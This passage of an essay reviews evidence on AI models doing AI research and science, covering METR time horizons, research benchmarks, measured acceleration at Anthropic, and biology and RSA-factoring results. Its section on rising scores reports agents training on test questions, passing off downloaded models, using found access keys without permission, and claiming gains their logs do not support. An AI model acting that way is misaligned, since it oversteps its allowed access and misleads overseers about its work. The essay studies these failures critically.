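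In November, METR replaced the task set with one whose tasks are much longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the new set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

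That is faster than most people close to the work expected. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. She gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week. The comparison is loose because the new tasks differ from the old ones.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend on the assumption that the human times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.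 Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

One bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as a tenfold increase. This makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth.

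### Experts, papers and base models

Some of METR's tasks come from its earlier benchmark, RE-Bench, which compared agents directly with human experts in 2024. It has seven machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a piece of code for graphics processors. Each problem starts with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts.

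With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now very old, but one of them still wrote graphics code that ran faster than any expert's. The experts made better use of extra time. Newer models' results on these problems are used to calculate the time horizon, and its growth suggests that the experts' advantage has shrunk a great deal.

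OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which break the work into 8,316 items on whether the code is right, whether it runs and whether the results match the paper. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agents earned most of their points for writing code and did badly on running it and matching the results. These scores are for models from before the spring of 2025, so they're a starting point and only weak evidence of what today's models can do.

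Post-training, the later stage of training, turns a base model that can only continue a text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single graphics processor, and the agent must raise the model's score as far as it can. The best agent in the first round reached 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' makers had post-trained.

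The two figures come from very different conditions. The makers weren't limited to ten hours on one processor, but they had to produce a model that is good at many things, while the agent could train for a single test. This narrower goal helps explain why GPT-5.1 Codex Max's version of a small Google model beat the official one on a test of using software tools, scoring 89%.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several later systems have improved on the first results. One, DataMaster, keeps a tree of attempts at preparing the training data and a memory of what worked. Another, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation. People designed these harnesses, so the higher scores partly reflect human work. RSI-Dojo tries to remove the dependence on human-designed harnesses by generating many post-training tasks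 and training a model on them, so that the model itself learns the skill.

### Does a rising score show research ability?

Some agents on PostTrainBench raised their scores without doing the work. They trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. In a similar case on RE-Bench, an agent was asked to train small models of several sizes and use them to predict how a larger one would perform, but it submitted a prediction without running the series of experiments.

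*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests for subtler failures by checking what an agent wrote against what it ran, without considering the final score. It examines the records of 119 runs on post-training, chip design and a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements the agents claimed matched the logged results.

An agent can in good faith report an improvement that isn't real. Suppose a test has 30 questions and the model's true success rate is 40%. Luck alone moves its score by about 9 percentage points from one test to another. If the agent tries ten changes that do nothing and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 54%, and the agent will report a gain of 14 points. A researcher would retest that change on new questions, and the gain would disappear.

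Shi and colleagues also counted how often an agent learned something from its experiments. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments, but it read the result and reached a conclusion it did not later withdraw in only 30 of them. On PostTrainBench, all six models they studied broke the rules at least once, for instance by choosing a random starting point because it happened to score well. A language model made these assessments. It had to quote the record for each one, and a program checked the quotations. Using a different model as the judge changed the scores by a median of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

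There is a good deal of evidence that agents merely optimise the number they are given, but doing so can still produce things people want. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best on an automatic test. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that Google had already used for over a year by the time of the announcement. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

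AlphaEvolve was also optimising a score, but the computing capacity it freed is valuable in itself, whereas a small model that had memorised thirty exam questions would be of no use to Google. A rising score is good evidence that a model can find methods, provided the gain holds up on fresh tests and in real use. But people chose the score in both cases, so the gains are no evidence that a model can judge which scores are worth raising.

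### Code, experiments and questions

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how agents perform in the laboratories' own research, on tasks that were not prepared as a benchmark. OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model's training for problems. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a model once it is trained.

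These figures don't fit the expectation that writing code would be easier than running experiments. The agents seem to do much worse on code that belongs to a large system, where every change affects something else, than on routine code.

There is less evidence on whether models can choose what to study, and it is less favourable. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a part of safety research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, and nobody has a quick way to mark a research direction.

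*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary office work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI had been more optimistic in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated researcher that could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

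The September claim and the November figures are compatible, because a system can finish some tasks that take several days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. OpenAI also said that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

There is still a large gap between a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks and a 46% success rate on OpenAI's tasks of a few hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark figures are badly misleading. He compares horizons at 80% reliability, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from a general index of model ability, he estimates that METR's chart would have shown a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured internally (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

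Some of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam uses the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Another objection is that real work includes tasks nobody could complete. If 15% of the requests in a company were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was.

Even so, a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain away, and it fits METR's own findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. The horizon seems best read as a measure of progress on clean, well-specified tasks, which are only part of research.

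### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A laboratory could also check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR staff spent eleven weeks doing this at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

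The published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it believed the information could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's conclusion, which the published index supports only loosely. METR took no payment, which makes its conclusion more credible, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure, the most important number here.

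The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic says in the documents for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

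Cotra also argues that a doubling means much more than it sounds. Progress in AI comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If each contributed half and the growth in computing stayed the same, the methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

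$$\text{rate of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

so tripling the rate with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10 because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about 12.

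The agreement between 10 and 12 is only limited reassurance, because Cotra's figure depends on AI having doubled the overall pace. If AI had sped it up by a factor of only 1.3, the same reasoning would give a far smaller figure. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. But the basic argument is sound. If AI has doubled the overall pace while the supply of computing grew as before, AI must be doing a great deal of the researchers' work.

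Anthropic's index could rise just as it has without models doing every kind of work that researchers do. For example, agents could write the code and run the experiments ten times as fast while people still choose every question.

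## What have models contributed to science outside mathematics?

An agent doing machine-learning research can run an experiment and score it on the same computer. In most of science, testing an idea requires lab work, such as growing bacteria or making a protein, so a company can announce a discovery long before anyone knows whether it is right. The cases below come from biology and cryptography. For each, it helps to ask what the model found, whether people already knew it, who chose the question, how many attempts failed and whether an experiment confirmed the result.

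### Google's AI co-scientist

José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London study how bacteria pass genes to one another. Some genes travel like phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria. The group works on cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can build a head but no tail, yet they spread between very different species.

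The group began this work in 2015 and eventually found out how the same DNA gets into different bacterial species. *ay ay ay ai*, a post on a microbiology blog, describes how cells release the heads, which carry the DNA, without tails. Outside the cell, the heads join phage tails released by other cells. Some of those tails come from phages that infect other species, so they let the DNA into those bacteria too.

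In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AI co-scientist on a question that experiments had already answered, because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate. The group had submitted a paper with the answer but not yet made it public. The system uses several agents, running on Google's Gemini models, to propose hypotheses, criticise and rewrite them, and rank them in a tournament. After two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the group's own.

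The design resembles First Proof's and has the same weakness, because closely related results can already be in print even when the answer itself is unpublished. In 2023 the group had published a paper on how these elements take phage tails, and the system received that paper. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction. The system may have reasoned that the restriction was unnecessary, or it may not have noticed it. Penadés says of the main hypothesis that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

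People have also objected that the right answer was one of five hypotheses, but this matters less than it seems because the system ranked it first. A group testing them in that order would have needed one test, compared with an average of three in random order. Still, a random ranking would put the right hypothesis first one time in five, so a single success is little evidence of how well the system ranks hypotheses.

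The headline of Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compares the two days with the group's ten years. Those years included the experiments needed to know which of the five hypotheses to believe, and the 2023 paper didn't exist for most of that time. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, and it is hard to write a question under those conditions without giving something away.

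The work has since appeared in the journal *Cell*, alongside the paper on the experiments, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Penadés says that the other four hypotheses all made sense and that his group had never thought of one of them, which it is now investigating. That will be a better test than the original, because nobody knows the result yet.

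Other groups have used the system on open questions. Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, describes a study in which it identified drug candidates that reduced scarring in a laboratory model of liver disease. It has also proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scientists reviewed its proposals and chose which to test, and some of those drugs inhibited cancer cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that such results show the system produced candidates that gained support in laboratory tests when experts guided the work. They don't show that a drug would help a patient, and they don't give a success rate for all the system's proposals, since the experts had already removed the ones they thought unpromising.

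### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that started from a much less specific question. Its scientists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use as laboratory tools. The search covered a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

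An agent made the discovery while following a tangent. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a phage and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems, and checked whether anyone had already published on it. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

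The row of repeats looks like CRISPR, a bacterial defence against phages that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. In CRISPR, the stretches between the repeats contain pieces of viral DNA, and the bacterium uses RNA copies of them to recognise invading viruses. Anthropic's scientists found that ART's row also produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. But the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and as of early October nobody knew what the system was for.

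Many biologists think such a finding is only the start of a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays one biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. CRISPR's history supports this. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from phages until 2007. However, Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR gene editing, read the ART paper and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

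The more serious dispute is about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for over a year. The team called them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. It had published nothing about them, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

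Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team could not access them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, though not the system around it. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

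Anthropic's descriptions of how much the scientists guided Claude differ a little. Its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credits the scientists with "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report divides the work into two phases. The search ran without people, and the scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

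*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that the agent noticed the repeats by reading the DNA. The session transcripts show it reading the DNA and commenting on the repeats, and signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This is also the simplest explanation, since the repeats are visible to anyone who looks. The report offers weaker evidence about why the agent looked beside that particular enzyme. Anthropic could test the explanation further by asking the same model about the enzyme without showing it any DNA. If the model still described the repeats, it would have learned of them from another source.

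If Anthropic's account is right, Claude independently found something that a team of specialists had also found and considered worth years of work. That is good evidence of ability even if the Copenhagen team came first, and in one respect better evidence than the co-scientist's result, because nobody had written a question around a known answer. ART came from one of the search's 19 reports, and the value of the search as a method depends on how many of the other 18 hold up.

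### OpenAI's protein designs

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, usually another protein. Many medicines work by binding, and specialised AI models already design binders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, tests whether a general-purpose model can do part of this design work with only reasoning and ordinary code.

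The model first proposed how the designed protein might touch its target, IL-7Rα. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would support this contact. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes in the first laboratory experiment, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. The company Onava made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

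| Experiment | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small binders for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for parts of five antibodies used as medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The lower two rows have much higher rates because the model started from antibodies that already bound and only had to change them without breaking them. The first row is the harder task, and its hits are uneven across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 for IL-17A and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the other targets. More than half of the hits therefore came from IL-17A, and the single hit on TrkA is thin evidence that the model can design for that target.

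The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, compared with OpenAI's 10.9%, but only some of the targets were the same. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported 354 binders from 1,320 designs, about 27%, and put the usual rate at 10% to 15%. Claude chose and ran the specialised models itself, with large amounts of computing and detailed instructions on protein design. The outside laboratory Adaptyv Bio, which tested many of Claude's designs, considers it at least as good as an expert at operating these tools. Operating them is a different skill from designing a shape without them, so OpenAI's result may well be the more novel one, despite its lower rate.

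Specialised models also chose which of GPT-6.2's designs to test, which probably accounts for part of the 10.9% hit rate, because a good filter can raise the hit rate of even mediocre designs. An experiment could separate the two contributions by applying the same filter to an equal number of RFdiffusion shapes, aimed at the same targets, and comparing the laboratory results.

The model may also have had some help from its training data. Four of the five targets are also on Anthropic's list, which consists mostly of standard test cases with published binders. Anthropic partly guarded against this by adding two newer targets and requiring Claude to check that its designs were original.

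A binding result also answers only the first of several questions. One is how tightly the protein holds on, which chemists express as a dissociation constant $K_d$. If a binder is present at concentration $c$, the fraction of target molecules that it occupies is

$$\frac{c}{c+K_d}$$

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a $K_d$ of 10 nanomolar binds half of the target molecules, and one with a $K_d$ of 1,000 nanomolar binds 1%. Both can count as hits in a sensitive test, but the weaker binder would need a far higher dose to have the same effect.

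A protein that binds tightly to its target may still be useless. PD-L1, one of OpenAI's targets, helps tumours by attaching to immune cells and switching them off. A protein that binds to the wrong side of PD-L1 won't stop it from doing this. A binding protein might also stick to other proteins, break down in the blood or provoke a harmful immune reaction. oaoage notes that all of this still has to be tested.

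Still, these are the best-documented biological successes, because both companies published how many designs they tested and how many failed. In Anthropic's campaign, none of the 90 designs for one smooth, flexible bacterial protein was confirmed to bind it. The success rates, however, leave out designs that the software rejected before anyone made them.

### Factoring RSA-896

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing documents. Its public key includes a number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures. To measure how hard the primes are to find, cryptographers try to factor challenge numbers from a published list.

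The public record for factoring had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude.

Factoring at this size relies on the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. Its basic idea also works on small numbers, such as 1,649. Dividing $41^2$ by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing $43^2$ leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is $6{,}400 = 80^2$. Since $41 \times 43$ leaves a remainder of 114, $114^2$ and $80^2$ differ by a multiple of 1,649. That difference is $(114-80)(114+80) = 34 \times 194$. 1,649 shares the factor 17 with 34 and the factor 97 with 194, and $17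 \times 97 = 1{,}649$.

For a real key, the computer has to collect a vast number of useful remainders, and many processors can share the search. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. This is better engineering of a known method. The work grows roughly in proportion to

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

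so RSA-896 should take about seven times as much work as the 2020 record. Six years of faster hardware could supply a good part of that. The agents' achievement was to make the software use the hardware, a job that needs rare expertise and that nobody had finished. The number of failed attempts hardly matters here, because the method is known to work if it gets enough computing.

By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Weis therefore thinks that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use.

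Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA keys is a better candidate for a new idea. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that agents, guided by human experts, found both weaknesses within weeks. One is a flaw in how people use RSA, unrelated to raw computing power, that lets attackers get around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Don Coppersmith showed in 1993 that an attacker with many numbers to factor can reuse part of the work, so the originality of this result depends on how far it goes beyond his method. It also matters how much of each idea came from the experts.

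### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

People chose the question in all of these cases. The closest to an exception is the agent that followed up the repeats in the phage's DNA, but it was working within a search that people had set. The models mostly made it faster to produce candidate hypotheses, protein shapes and versions of a program.

In mathematics, it is often enough for a model to produce a few correct candidates among many wrong ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates and 1% of them are correct. If they are proofs in Lean, a computer can check them all and keep the ten correct ones. If they are hypotheses in biology and the laboratory can test only twenty, a random selection will usually contain no correct ones. If the hypotheses were ranked well enough that one in ten of those tested was correct, the laboratory would find two. Much of the value outside mathematics therefore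 lies in choosing what to test, and models often had help with that choice. Scientists picked the leukaemia drugs, and specialised software picked OpenAI's proteins.

A factorization, like a result in mathematics, is easy to check, since anyone can multiply the two primes and compare the product with $N$. Anthropic observes that most discoveries made with AI so far have come from fields where checking is relatively fast. This may be because models are better at those fields, but it would also happen if models were equally good at every field and laboratories hadn't yet finished testing their results in the slower ones.

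An experiment can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's campaign originally had 16 protein targets, but the company reports results for only 15. The sixteenth protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, so nobody could tell which of Claude's designs had worked.

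## Which task would count as evidence of hard human-level thinking?

People began arguing about which results would count when there were still very few. In February 2025, three people who write about AI on the forum LessWrong took different positions. Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical theories of ideal intelligence, held that language models had made no novel connections in any science. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought they might have. Thane Ruthenis proposed the stricter test of whether models produce and recognise insights as often as a human scientist does.

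In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth (2025) listed what he would expect to see if AI that matches people at any intellectual task were coming before 2030. His list included better play at the video game Pokémon, fewer invented facts and a few novel discoveries. He wrote that novel insights would do most to change his mind, and that he would also change it if METR's trend in time horizons held up.

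### A bet on eight hours

Wyeth then made a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people before 2030. Wyeth bet that no model would reach a task length of eight hours on METR's benchmark by 2027, because he expected progress to stall between 4 and 16 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6's results settled the bet in February 2026. METR's set then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Wyeth conceded. For a couple of months he had expected to lose, but the score still surprised him, and he now thought it more likely than not that very capable AI would arrive very soon.

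Wyeth was right to pay, but the bet was a poor test of the original disagreement. While the bet was still open, another sceptic said they would also bet on eight hours, despite doubting that language models would ever become generally intelligent. They argued that a model may be able to retrieve a stored template for a problem that a person has to understand in a new way. People on both sides of the argument about insight could therefore expect the same result.

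A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR (2026) found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon in software would have a 5- to 12-minute horizon for this kind of computer use. METR also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, so the amount of work in a task may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model.

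### What became of the three positions

Later in 2025, Wyeth said that a model would prove him wrong about novel insights if it output a proof of a conjecture that interested mathematicians. That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs about quantum computing. Its first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and within half an hour it suggested a function that worked. Somebody then found a better trick, which also answered a question that Aaronson's paper had left open. Wyeth was unsure whether GPT-5's step counted, and said that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind.

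The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was much more convincing. It met his condition and connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had connected for this purpose. Demski's answer has held up better than Wyeth's, though it committed him to less.

Ruthenis's test is harder to apply because nobody counts a human scientist's failed ideas. The October release probably contains more solved problems than any mathematician could produce in a year, but a solved problem may not be the same thing as an insight. In September 2026, Ruthenis called all AI-generated mathematics so far, including the Navier–Stokes proof, "conceptually stale" (*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*). He means that the constructions are laborious and hard to get right, but use known pieces in predictable ways. He finds it telling that models produced a result as big as the Navier–Stokes proof before even a small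 conceptual insight. He admits that "novel" and "stale" may not be quite the right categories.

A reply to Ruthenis suggests telling the two apart by how long experts take to understand the work. Other experts need days or months to absorb a great mathematician's new work, because they have to learn new ways of thinking. According to the reply, experts with the right background could follow the AI proofs almost immediately. This test is useful, but experts can be slow to understand a proof for other reasons. Nobody can yet follow the Riemann proof, and that may be because it contains new concepts or because it is enormous and badly explained.

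### Weighing a pass and a failure

All three were asking how far a result should change someone's mind. Probability theory has a rule for this, which uses odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1. After a model passes a test,

$$\text{new odds that it is able} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass if able})}{P(\text{pass if not able})}$$

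If the model fails the task, the fraction uses the chances of failing instead. "Able" needs a definite meaning, which requires filling in the blanks in Tao's template.

Here are two invented cases. The first is an exam whose answers are in the training data. An able model always passes, and any other model passes 80% of the time. The second is an open problem, which an able model solves 30% of the time and any other model 1% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided about whether a model is able should revise their view as follows.

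| | Contaminated exam | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if able | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of passing if not able | 80% | 1% |
| Odds after a pass are multiplied by | 1.25 | 30 |
| Odds after a failure are multiplied by | 0 | 0.71 |
| Belief that the model is able, after a pass | 56% | 97% |
| Belief that the model is able, after a failure | 0% | 41% |

Passing the exam is very weak evidence that a model is able. Failing it is strong evidence against ability but not decisive, because real exams have faulty answer keys that can make an able model fail. If able models failed 2% of the time, a failure would multiply the odds that the model is able by 0.1, lowering the probability from 50% to 9%. Solving the open problem is strong evidence of ability, while failing to solve it changes little. A hard exam is therefore useful for ruling models out, and an open problem for ruling them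 in.

Two reasonable people can see the same proof and still disagree if they started with different estimates of the model's ability. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is capable of hard human-level thinking should move to 77% after it solves the open problem, but just to 12% after it passes the exam.

### What makes a test strong

A test is strong evidence of ability only if a model without the ability would rarely pass it. Most of the flaws described in earlier sections make such a model more likely to pass. The next table starts with the open problem above, where a pass multiplies the odds by 30, and adds one flaw at a time. The numbers are again invented.

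| Flaw | A pass now multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| There is a 10% chance that the model can look up or remember a solution | 3.4 |
| The company tried 100 such problems and announced only that it had a success | 1.6 |
| The checker accepts 5% of wrong proofs | 5.6 |
| A hint raises the success rates from 30% and 1% to 50% and 10% | 5 |
| Hardly anyone had tried the problem, so the rates are 60% and 15% | 4 |

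Hidden attempts weaken the evidence most. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem solves at least one of 100 problems 63% of the time, so it would probably have a success to announce. Choosing the problem after seeing the results has the same effect. Someone has to fix the tasks in advance and count every attempt. If the model then solves one of ten problems, the odds that it is able rise by a factor of only 1.3, which is fair because an able model should have solved about three.

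The other rows give the remaining requirements: no solution should already be available, the checking must be reliable, and the developers must disclose what people contributed. It also matters whether specialists value the result (last row), because they have probably tried to solve the problems they care about.

The list should also include how much compute the model used. Ruthenis points out that a program writing random proofs would eventually prove anything provable. A success is therefore weak evidence of hard thinking unless we know that the model had too little compute to succeed by random search.

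*From Solvers to Research* gives a similar list for judging mathematical claims and distinguishes three meanings of "reproducing a result": running the finished proof through the checker again, repeating the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Only repeating the process shows whether the model would succeed again, and outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model.

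First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős meet most of these conditions, but both give the model a finished statement to prove. The proposals below test the parts of research that come before there is a statement to prove.

### The AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak named a test after AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. In the test, an AI must settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside theory.

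The statement really is elementary. Multiply out

$$q\,(1-q)^{24}(1-q^2)^{24}(1-q^3)^{24}\cdots = q - 24q^2 + 252q^3 - \dots$$

and call the number in front of $q^n$ $\tau(n)$. In 1916, Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime $p$, ignoring the sign, $\tau(p)$ is at most $2p^{11/2}$. For $p=2$ the value is 24 and the limit about 90.5. For $p=3$ they are 252 and about 842.

Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof depends on a vast amount of geometry that other mathematicians developed after the problem was posed, though nothing in the statement he proved suggests that geometry is relevant. The test is attractive because an AI that found a proof from the statement alone would presumably have to invent a theory of its own.

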